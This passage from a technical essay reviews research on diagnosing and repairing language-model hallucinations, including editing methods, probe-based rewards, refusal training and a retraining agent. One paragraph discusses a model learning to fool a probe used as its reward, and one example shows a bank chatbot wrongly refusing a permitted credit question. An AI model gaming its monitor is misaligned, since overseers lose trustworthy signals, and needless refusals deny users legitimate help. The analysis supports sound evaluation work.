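This is a good example of a diagnosis that leads to a particular repair. The team didn't simply train on the failed tasks, and the improvement is far too large to be chance. But the team compared the instruction-tuned model before the repair with a fine-tuned version of the base model after it, so some of the improvement could have come from the different starting model or from extra practice at infilling. Fine-tuning the same base model on the same programs, split in the old way, would separate these effects. A simpler check would be to correct the indentation in the old answers automatically and run them again. If indentation was the main problem, many should then pass.

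#### What does training on the test items show?

IBM's other case concerns GraphQL, a language for requesting data. Granite-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote correct queries for about 20% of the test questions, and better prompts raised this only to 27%. The team then added the test questions to the training data and tested the model again, which it calls a glass-ceiling test. Accuracy rose to 96%, and the team concluded that the model had lacked exposure to GraphQL in training.

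That conclusion may be right, but the 96% is weak evidence for it. A model that has trained on a question and its answer can reproduce the answer without learning to write queries. One control would be to train another copy on the same questions with the answers shuffled, so that each question has the wrong query, and measure how many of those queries it reproduces. If it also reproduces about 96%, the original result shows only that the model can memorise the test.

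The model scored 96% after training on the answers, so a faulty grader, a prompt that was cut short, and a model too small for the task are all unlikely. A low score would have been more informative, because any of these problems could have caused it.

The team's next step gives better evidence for the diagnosis. They trained the model on 10,000 GraphQL examples, and accuracy rose to about 50%, or about 60% when they mixed the same examples into roughly a million others on general and technical subjects such as mathematics and coding. The model had not seen the test items this time, so a shortage of GraphQL examples was very probably part of the cause. That shortage doesn't easily explain why adding the other examples raised accuracy by another 10 points. The team also checked that the fine-tuning hadn't damaged the model's other abilities.

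Nobody knows how much of the remaining gap between 60% and 96% is due to memorisation. The glass-ceiling test is even less useful for factual questions, because training DeepSeek-V3 on Kalai's birthday should produce the right date whether the model originally lacked the date or knew it but failed to recall it.

### Failures that reinforcement learning leaves in place

Reinforcement learning also retrains a model on its own failures. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) describes a group of failures that it hardly affected. Wang and Chen trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 on school mathematics and looked for phrases that appeared mostly in wrong attempts, such as "Let's recheck" and "there's a mistake". Late in training, attempts with one of these phrases succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 44% for the rest. Accuracy on the training questions rose from 0.2% to 47%, but the share of attempts with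 such phrases stayed between 5% and 7%.

Wang and Chen suggest that the model has too few successful attempts of this kind to learn from. They therefore tried to supply what was missing before reinforcement learning began, in four steps:

1. They searched the pretraining text for the failure phrases.
2. They kept about 2,000 tokens around each match, for a total of 35 million tokens.
3. They continued pretraining the base model on this text.
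4. They repeated the same reinforcement learning.

The matched control was the same amount of text found with neutral phrases such as "step 1". Text found with failure phrases led to higher final accuracy than the control in 10 of 11 settings. If the two kinds of text were equally good and the settings were independent, that would happen less than 1% of the time. The settings aren't fully independent, because several use the same models or retrieved text, but the result is still fairly convincing.

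The gains are small. On school mathematics, with the extra text added at an early stage, average accuracy over three runs was 38.2%, compared with 36.2% for the control and 37.4% with no extra text. Repeated runs typically differed by about one percentage point, so the advantage over no extra text could be chance. With a larger amount of text, a billion tokens, Qwen3-4B's average score before reinforcement learning fell from 37.5% to 18.8% on a set of mathematics and science tests.

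It is also unclear whether the repair worked by removing the cause. Qwen3-4B had failed every time it wrote "the inverse of A", and after the extra training it succeeded in 49.9% of such attempts. The text seems to have supplied a missing skill, but the model also used the phrase in 2,219 attempts instead of 56, and some of the new attempts may have been on easier problems. OLMo2 used "Let's recheck" almost four times as often after the extra training, but its success rate in those attempts rose only from 5.6% to 6.3%. The control text also raised success after the failure phrases by a similar amount. Wang and Chen acknowledge that they can't attribute the overall gain to the diagnosed failures alone.

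The study is unusual in testing whether a repair lasts. In the early-stage experiment, the model kept its advantage over the control after another 840 million tokens of general training and then reinforcement learning. When the team added the text after the general training instead, the advantage on school mathematics shrank to 0.6 points, and the model did slightly worse on a mixture of tasks than with no extra text.

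Most of these failures are errors of reasoning, so the results may not carry over to invented facts. The closest case comes from trivia questions, where Qwen3-4B's failures often contained phrases such as "a more fitting answer", which it used when switching from one answer to another. That could be a recall failure, and text that shows how to reason might help with it, but such text wouldn't supply a birthday the model had never learned.

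### Training a model to decline

Training a model to decline to answer is a suitable fix when it lacks the relevant fact, since developers can't teach it every researcher's birthday. If earlier training rewarded guessing, giving credit for "I don't know" also addresses that cause of the errors.

Training a model to decline is a poor remedy for recall failures, because it hides facts that the model has stored. GPT-5 had encoded about three quarters of the WikiProfile facts that it failed to recall even with thinking, and this training would hide those. The encoded share would probably be much lower for facts rarer than those on Wikipedia.

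A developer can reduce this problem by first using the re-elicitation test to identify the questions that the model gets right under several rewordings. The developer could then train the model to answer those questions and decline only the rest. Some lucky guesses will still be mistaken for knowledge.

The results should include how many questions the model answered correctly before retraining but now declines to answer. Llama 3, for example, stopped answering many such questions after Cheang and colleagues trained it to decline. A developer can ask these questions again in other wordings or with thinking turned on. If the right answers come back, the model still has the facts, and the training has only made it less likely to state them.

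### Editing a single fact

Editing methods change a small part of a model so that it gives a new answer to a particular question. The evidence suggests that they often leave the old answer in the model, whereas an ideal repair for a hallucination would replace the stored falsehood with the truth.

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) studied ROME and a similar editing method, MEMIT. A typical edit makes the model say that Marie Curie discovered krypton instead of radium. The team trained a mask to undo thousands of different edits by setting selected parameters in the edited layer to zero. They then applied the mask to edits it had not been trained on.

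Removing 4.5 to 15.3% of the layer's parameters made the original answer more probable than the edited one again in 68 to 82% of these new cases. The mask that selected the parameters was the same for every fact and contained no information about these ones, so it couldn't have supplied the answers, and the model must still have contained them. According to the team, the edit creates such a strong signal that later attention layers give it more weight than the original fact.

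These edits replaced true answers with false ones, while a developer fixing hallucinations would do the reverse. A false association may be weaker than a well-learned fact and easier to erase. But if it survives an edit as the true answers did, a later change to the model could bring it back. Some edits are harder to undo than others, as Guo and colleagues found when they edited the layers that look up a fact.

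Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine editing methods with questions that should be easy for a model that has learned the new fact. One edit changes the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. After the edit, the team asked the model whether the statement "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" was true or false. On one set of facts, the edited versions of Qwen2.5-7B gave the new answer to the original question 65 to 94% of the time, depending on the method. But they labelled the matching statement true only 27 to 37% of the time, below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing. We would expect this if the old facts were still there, although a general tendency to answer "false" could also contribute.

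The edited models also often gave the new answer when the sentence was negated. After MEMIT edits on the same set of facts, Llama-3-8B gave the new answer 98.2% of the time, but it also gave it 69.4% of the time in negated sentences such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". On another set of facts, all nine methods produced this error less than 10% of the time. To know how much of the error comes from editing, we would also need to know how often an unedited model gives the same answer with and without "not".

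Editing can also damage other facts. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) gives the example of a model that was edited to place the Eiffel Tower in New York and then tended to place the Pyramids there too. The edit would have passed a test that covered only the Eiffel Tower.

Success rates also fall when the test is closer to ordinary use. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), ROME's success rate with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on one set of questions falls from 95.5% under the usual evaluation to 58.5% under a more realistic one. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024) is more relevant here because it uses more than 6,000 real hallucinations instead of invented facts. It tests whether an edit works, carries over to other wordings and related questions, leaves other facts alone, and survives attempts to undo it. The editing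 methods mostly had limited success on these measures.

Newer methods may do better. *REACT* (2025) reports fewer side effects than other methods, with gains on both edited and related questions. The method changes the model's activations when a classifier detects that an edit is relevant. This could help prevent a known error, but it may not remove its cause, because the old association can remain in the parameters.

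### Using a probe as the reward

Checking every statement a model makes during training is expensive, so researchers have tried using the model's activations to decide which responses to reward. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire did this with Gemma 3 12B. One probe finds factual claims in a response, and another estimates whether each claim is false. If a claim is probably false, the system prompts the model to keep, retract or correct it. Further probes score the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

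The system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only a small part of this came from changing the model's original answers:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The retrained model makes fewer false claims by itself | 10 |
| Corrections placed in the response make later claims more accurate | 35 |
| Retractions and corrections resolve the claims they address | 13 |

The system achieves the full 58% reduction only if it keeps monitoring the model and chooses the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Without the monitor, the reduction is 10%, so most of the benefit comes from catching errors after the model makes them rather than from removing their cause.

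The retrained model made an average of 63.4 factual claims per response, compared with 63.6 before, so it didn't achieve the 10% reduction by saying less. Its scores on standard tests were also similar, apart from a fall from 69.2% to 67.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. One weakness is that Gemini 2.5 Pro both labelled the training data for the probes and judged the final results. If it consistently labels certain false claims as true, both the training and the evaluation will miss them.

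Training also aimed for a 60 to 40 ratio of corrections to retractions. A model can correct a claim after a recall failure, because it has the right fact stored, and retract the claim after an encoding failure, because it doesn't. Training on both responses therefore suits these failures better than teaching the model to decline everything. But Prasad and colleagues didn't test which facts the model had encoded, so it isn't known how often its choice between correcting and retracting was right because it depended on whether the fact was stored.

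A model might also learn to fool the probe instead of becoming more accurate. The team tried to prevent this by calculating rewards from a frozen copy of the original model, whose activations the training couldn't change. The probes worked about as well on the retrained model as on the original, which is encouraging, but longer training might change that.

Even if the model doesn't learn to fool the probe, it can learn only from errors that the probe detects. The monitor caught 56% of the false claims in the final test. If Goodfire's probes, like those of Cheang and colleagues, often miss errors based on a strong but misleading association, the training would have had little effect on those errors. Comparing the number of false claims about famous and obscure subjects before and after training would help test this.

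## What would a systematic debugging workflow involve?

Researchers have developed many ways to diagnose a hallucination, but interviews suggest that few developers debug their models in a fixed order. For *iNNspector*, Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady (2024) interviewed three people who build neural networks. One said he "occasionally" debugged his models systematically, usually when something was fundamentally wrong with their performance. The others relied on trial and error or switched to a new architecture. The developers also preferred a rule of thumb, "always use 100", to inspecting neurons when choosing the size of one part of a generative network.

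Zohra and Johnson (2025), in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, got similar answers from four academic researchers. The researchers relied heavily on print statements, their own scripts and manual inspection, and their monitoring tools helped little in finding causes. One noticed that a model did poorly on names that seemed to come from a certain ethnic group, then found more data with such names and retrained the model. Too little data was a reasonable suspicion, but the researcher apparently didn't test it before retraining.

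Seven people are too few to show how common this is, and most of their work didn't involve chatbots. van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, mostly models they can reach only through a company's interface. Many had collected evaluation results but couldn't use them to make improvements, because they couldn't tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the retrieval or the model, which is what diagnosis should establish.

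In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2025) interviewed five practitioners, who mostly judged changes by gut feeling. In one team, three developers spent an hour or two trying about 100 queries and kept the prompt if the results looked good. Another team could arrange human review only about once a month.

A user study in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) provides some evidence that a structured method would help. People with no experience of a language task spent two hours looking for bugs in a model. Those who had a method for testing one capability at a time wrote many more tests and found more severe problems than those who worked unaided, although the participants rated the severity themselves. The study did not measure how well they explained the errors they found.

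### IBM's four phases

Shbita and colleagues at IBM propose a workflow that covers explanation and repair as well. It has four phases:

1. **Issue detection.** The team finds out where the model fails most visibly, using standard benchmarks if there are any. It doesn't look for causes yet.
2. **Evidence gathering.** The team collects test questions and decides what counts as a good answer. If no test exists, it writes a small one by hand and expands it with generated examples. For an agent, it logs every step.
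3. **Behavioural analysis.** The team sorts the results by subject, length and format, and looks at token probabilities if it can get them. It may also fine-tune the model to see whether more data helps.
4. **Iterative refinement.** The team changes the prompt, the sampling settings, the test or the training data, then tests the model again and repeats the cycle.

The evidence for the framework comes from IBM's own cases. In one, Granite-3.3-8B-Instruct calculated the time from 5 a.m. on 19 November to 6 a.m. on 25 November as "0.75 days, 6 hours, and 0 minutes". The right answer is 6 days and 1 hour. The team sorted errors like this into patterns, such as confusing BC with AD or being off by one, and generated training examples for each pattern. Accuracy on a benchmark of such problems rose from 25.4% to 48.9%.

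A further comparison suggests that targeting the model's failures helped. One of the team's filters kept only generated questions that the original model got wrong. The model scored 60% on a set of 1,850 problems when retrained with this filter and 54% when retrained without it. The filter may also have changed the amount of training data, so better targeting may not explain the full 6-point difference.

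In another case, models had to turn a written description into Mermaid, a text format for diagrams. No suitable test existed, so the team built one. After they added worked examples to the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 64.6 to 80.6 and Granite's from 47.0 to 73.9. The examples contained correct Mermaid code, so the improvement doesn't show whether the models didn't know Mermaid's syntax or knew it but failed to use it.

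The third case is closest to hallucination because the agent, which investigated faults in computer systems, kept making up component and tool names. The team added tool descriptions and constraints to the prompt, along with other changes, and reports a much lower hallucination rate. But the published scores cover only three incidents, of which two improved and one stayed the same.

Together with the infilling, GraphQL and benchmark cases, these examples show that people can use the framework on quite different problems, but not that it works better than ordinary debugging. The team that designed the framework also chose the cases, which it calls illustrative, and never compared its engineers with others who worked without the framework. For a fair comparison, researchers would give two groups of developers the same planted faults and the same amount of time, then count the causes each group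 identified and the repairs that worked on unseen cases.

The framework's standard for a diagnosis is also too low. Shbita and colleagues say that refinement should test hypotheses about causes, but they don't require developers to write down beforehand what result would refute a hypothesis. Without that step, a team can easily take any improvement as confirmation.

### An agent that diagnoses and retrains

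Atreja, White and colleagues (2026), in *Pioneer Agent*, automate a similar cycle for small models. Their agent runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and starts from a log in which a person or program has marked each of the small model's answers right or wrong. It works as follows:

1. It groups the failures into clusters and labels each one "fixable" by training or "external", for example because the input was ambiguous.
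2. For each fixable cluster, it writes new inputs that should cause the same failure and runs the model on them. This is called a probe set.
3. It builds a training set from corrected failures, similar inputs with different right answers, and some of the model's earlier training data.
4. It trains a new version from the original base model, so that any new fault must come from the current training set and not from earlier repairs.
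5. It tests the new version on the old failures and on a sample of inputs that the model used to handle correctly.

By default, the agent accepts the new version only if it passes at least 96% of the cases that failed before and has at most two regressions. Otherwise, the agent tries again or goes back to the previous version.

In one test, a model sorted 2,999 requests to a digital assistant into 30 categories and got 453 wrong. Many questions about flights and replacement bank cards began with "how long", and the model put them in a general category for questions about time. A new version trained on 1,254 examples got 450 of the 453 right. One of the three remaining errors was in the answer key, which listed a request about the weather as a question about a replacement card. The agent then added 17 examples to fix the other two, but the score fell from 99.3% to 98.5%, so it restored the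 previous version.

Atreja and colleagues summarise this as a rise from 84.9% to 99.3%, but the two figures measure different things. The first is the share of all 2,999 requests that the original model got right, and the second is the share of the 453 known failures that the new version fixed. The corrected failures were also in the training data, so the new version may have memorised some of them. The probe sets could have been an independent test, but the agent used them for training too.

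The check for regressions is better, but allowing up to two can still let through many errors. The new version got one of 198 previously correct requests wrong. At that rate, it would get about 13 of all 2,546 wrong. A version with two regressions would also pass the check, and it would get about 26 wrong.

In a second test, a model had to find the names of people, places and organisations in news text. It marked 11,367 names that weren't there and missed only 1,890. The agent concluded that the model marked names too readily, so it trained the model on many passages containing no names, moved to a larger version, and raised the confidence threshold for reporting a name to 0.99. The number of texts with errors fell from 2,740 to 821. The diagnosis is plausible, but the agent made all three changes at once. Testing a higher threshold on the original model first would have taken much less work.

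#### How much does the diagnosis add?

Atreja and colleagues also simulated seven deployments in which 15%, then 25%, then 40% of the logged examples were corrupted. The agent's models improved or held steady. On the five tasks scored by accuracy, models that retrained on everything finished 16.5 to 43 percentage points behind. However, those models trained on many wrong corrections and had no way to return to an earlier version.

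A fairer comparison used mathematics problems and gave every method the correct answers:

| Training data | All 572 problems | Noisy problems | Clean problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.6% | 49.4% | 66.3% |
| Everything, 40% corrupted | 64.4% | 55.1% | 76.9% |
| Clean problems only | 71.2% | 62.6% | 82.5% |
| Chosen by the agent | 72.2% | 61.7% | 86.2% |

The agent's advantage over clean data is one point, or about six problems. Atreja and colleagues suggest that carefully chosen noisy examples made the model more robust, but it did slightly worse on noisy problems than the model trained only on clean examples. Most of the benefit seems to come from leaving out corrupted data, which a developer could do without diagnosing each failure in detail.

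The agent's diagnoses can also be hard to check. On trivia questions, it attributed 89% of a 3-billion-parameter model's failures to missing knowledge and stopped training. Small models do lack many facts, but Atreja and colleagues don't describe a re-elicitation test that would separate facts the model lacked from facts it knew but failed to recall.

The runs with reported costs ranged from \$3.48 to \$54.98 each, so a developer could easily afford to set aside some failures from every cluster for testing only.

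### A procedure in order of cost

In a fuller procedure, the developer would start with the checks that take the least effort, commit to a prediction, and end with a test on unseen cases. The table lists the steps and shows which are possible for someone who can only prompt a model and read its answers.

| Step | What it decides | With only an interface to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reproduce the error | Whether the error is stable, occasional or gone | Possible |
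| 2. Check the answer key | Whether the answer was wrong at all | Possible |
| 3. Check the inputs and retrieval | Whether the model received what it needed | Possible for one's own prompts and documents |
| 4. Reword the question | Whether the model can produce the answer without new information | Possible |
| 5. Compare model versions | Whether an update introduced the error | Possible while the old version is still available |
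| 6. Inspect activations or training data | Which association or passage contributed to the error | Usually impossible, apart from some token probabilities |
| 7. State a diagnosis and a prediction | What result would prove the diagnosis wrong | Possible |
| 8. Intervene | Whether changing the suspected cause changes the error | Possible for prompts, documents and settings, and sometimes for fine-tuning |
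| 9. Retest on unseen cases | Whether the repair works more widely and what it breaks | Possible |

Someone with only an interface therefore mainly loses step 6 and some of the repairs. They can still find that a model gives the right date under seven of ten wordings and change the prompt accordingly, but finding the misleading association behind the other three answers would be much harder.

**Reproducing the error** takes more than one attempt. If a model gives a false date 30% of the time, there is a 17% chance that the error won't appear in any of five attempts, and a 3% chance that it won't appear in any of ten. An error that never returns may have come from the serving software, or from a document that has since changed. The developer should repeat the original request exactly, including the system prompt and settings. In one of Pioneer Agent's runs, accuracy dropped to 11% because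 the evaluation left out the required system prompt.

**The answer key** comes second because the later tests depend on it. Otherwise, cost alone wouldn't be quite the right way to order the checks, since a slightly dearer check may be much more likely to find the cause. Suppose that each error has one cause, that check $i$ costs $c_i$, and that it finds the cause with probability $p_i$. The average cost is lowest when the developer starts with the highest value of

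$$\frac{p_i}{c_i}$$

If reading the fetched documents takes two minutes and explains 25% of errors, its value is 12.5% per minute. If comparing versions takes five minutes and explains 10%, its value is 2% per minute, so a team should read the documents first. It won't know these probabilities at the start but can estimate them after diagnosing a few dozen errors.

**Comparing versions** is more useful when the team knows what changed between them. In 2023, Meta described HawkEye, an internal toolkit that guides engineers through a decision tree for debugging its recommendation and ranking models. When a product's results suddenly get worse, the engineer first finds the model responsible, then the version, then the inputs that changed its predictions, and finally the data pipeline that produced those inputs. Meta says this cut debugging time by an order of magnitude, but doesn't explain how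 it measured the reduction. Tracing a chatbot's errors is harder because it has no fixed list of inputs, but the order of the search would be similar.

**Stating a diagnosis** means writing down which new cases should fail and which shouldn't. Lee and Kahng built a tool that encourages part of this. In one example, a bank's chatbot refuses to explain how to manage a credit score because the customer also mentions applying for jobs. The user writes down why the refusal was wrong, and the tool generates three similar questions to see whether the chatbot refuses those too. Three questions are a small sample, since a chatbot that wrongly refused 60% of all credit questions for some other reason would refuse all three 22% of the time. The developer should also try credit questions that don't mention jobs, which the chatbot should answer if the diagnosis is right.

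**The intervention** should change only the suspected cause and be compared with a matched control. **The final test** needs new cases of the same kind and a sample of questions that the model used to answer correctly. Generated questions can supply some of the new cases. In Lee and Kahng's simulations of content moderation, 63.5% of the inputs that their tool designed to be difficult exposed a failure, compared with 3.1% of typical inputs. Difficult questions like these help find faults quickly, but their failure rate would greatly exaggerate how often users see a fault.

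### An invented example with 200 false dates

Suppose a museum has a chatbot that says when works of art were made. It answers questions about the museum's own works from the catalogue, and questions about other works from what its language model learned in training. An automatic grader flags 200 answers for giving false dates, and all 200 recur when the developer repeats the questions. The example and its numbers are invented.

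The developer first compares the answer key with reliable sources. In 20 cases the key is wrong and the chatbot is right. Another 50 questions are about works in the catalogue, but the search didn't fetch the right page. The chatbot answers these correctly once the developer pastes that page into the prompt. The chatbot answered the remaining 130 questions from memory. The developer tries ten rewordings of each of these. The right year appears at least once for 80 questions and never for the other 50.

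| Group | Repair | What would refute this choice |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with a wrong key | Correct the key and leave the model alone | A better source supports the key |
| 50 without the needed page | Improve the search | The search now fetches the page, but the answer is still wrong |
| 80 recovered by rewording | Change the standard prompt or turn on thinking | A matched control helps just as much, or new questions of this kind don't improve |
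| 50 not recovered | Supply a source, or have the chatbot decline | Thinking or another setting reliably produces the right year |

The group of 80 probably includes some lucky guesses. If the chatbot doesn't know a work's date but can narrow it to 30 equally likely years, it has about a 29% chance of guessing the right year at least once in ten independent attempts. About 71% of such questions would therefore end up in the group of 50. If that group contains nothing else, the chatbot lacks the date for about 50 / 0.71 = 70 works, and about 20 of the 80 recoveries were guesses. Requiring three right answers out of ten would cut the chance of a lucky recovery to about 0.4%, but it would also exclude many facts that the chatbot has stored but rarely recalls.

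The developer can leave some cases unsettled by putting questions the chatbot answers correctly in only one of ten tries into a middle group. For these questions, the chatbot reasons before answering and declines if its answers differ.

#### What happens if the developer retrains on everything

A developer who skips the diagnosis might fine-tune the model on the key's answers to all 200 questions. If the model memorises them, its score on these questions rises from 0 to 200, but only 180 of its answers are right. The key is wrong on the other 20, which the model used to answer correctly. All four groups also get perfect scores, so the developer can't tell from the scores that they had different causes.

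To see what each approach has achieved, the developer needs new questions. Suppose there are 180 that the original chatbot got wrong, with correct keys and the same mix of causes:

| Type of new question | Retrained on all 200: correct | Separate repairs: correct | Separate repairs: declined | Separate repairs: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed page missing (50) | 4 | 44 | 0 | 6 |
| Recovered by rewording (80) | 30 | 60 | 5 | 15 |
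| Not recovered (50) | 1 | 2 | 40 | 8 |
| All (180) | 35 | 106 | 45 | 29 |

The retrained model answers 35 of the 180 questions correctly, or 19%. It never declines, so its other 145 answers are false. The separate rows show that retraining helped mainly with recall and did very little for the catalogue questions, because the search still doesn't fetch the right pages. Someone who looked only at the overall result would miss this difference and might conclude that retraining helps a little and that more examples might help more.

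These numbers are invented, so they aren't evidence that separate repairs work better, and real results might show the opposite. If retraining had fixed 70 of the 80 new questions that rewording can recover, it would have been the better repair for that group. The developer can find this out only by recording each group's results separately.

### What to record

The record should let someone else repeat the diagnosis. For each error, it should include the complete prompt, the documents the search returned, the model version, the settings, the answer, and the source for the correct answer. It should also include the tests that found nothing. The developer should write down the prediction before running each test. One of the researchers Zohra and Johnson interviewed already has scripts that write the details of every failure to a table, which is a good start.

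The record should allow more than one cause for each failure. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) examines 243 failed attempts by language models to fix software problems. The researchers compared each model's changes with those of a human developer, found the earliest breakdown that was mainly responsible for the failure, and gave it a single label. This makes the results easy to count, but for a false date it would force a choice between the missing page and the model's tendency to answer without one.

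### When to stop

A developer can stop diagnosing when the remaining explanations all lead to the same repair. If the museum decides to add pages about outside works to its catalogue, it no longer matters much whether the chatbot had stored their dates.

Repairs should stop when new attempts break about as much as they fix. Pioneer Agent stopped when its 17 extra examples made the model worse. Atreja and colleagues found that performance typically improved over the first two to four rounds of training and then declined.

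Repeated attempts also make the test less reliable. If a useless repair has a 5% chance of passing by luck, ten useless repairs have a 40% chance of at least one passing. The developer can avoid this by keeping a separate set of questions and using it only once, at the end. Pioneer Agent has no such set when it trains a model for a new task. It makes up to 13 attempts and reports the best score on the same questions it used to choose between them, so those scores are probably a little too high.

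### When to contain an error first

Sometimes an error is too harmful to leave in place while developers look for its cause. A company can contain the harm, even if the cause remains, by returning to an earlier version of the model, blocking a type of question, requiring a source for every answer, or having a person check answers before users see them.

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot answers 10,000 questions a day about doses and gives a false dose in one of every 500 answers. It would give 20 false doses a day, or 140 if diagnosis takes a week. Sending those questions to a pharmacist in the meantime would be slow and expensive, but clearly better than letting the chatbot keep answering them. A museum whose chatbot sometimes gets dates wrong could reasonably leave it running and add a note that dates may be wrong.

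Before rolling back the model, the team should save the current version, the logs and the fetched documents, because the error may be impossible to reproduce afterward. The team can then use the rollback as a test. If the false doses disappear, something that changed between the two versions probably contributed. If they continue, the fault is more likely in the documents, the search, or something else both versions share.

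Containment has drawbacks. Meta notes that returning to an older model helps immediately, but its predictions get worse as it becomes outdated, so engineers still have to find the cause. A chatbot that declines all questions about doses withholds 499 correct answers for every false one it prevents.

The record should label the measure as containment and include the condition for removing it. Otherwise someone may remove it too early, as happened with Anthropic's workaround for missing tokens. A good condition would be that the model passes the original failing cases, and new ones like them, with the measure switched off.
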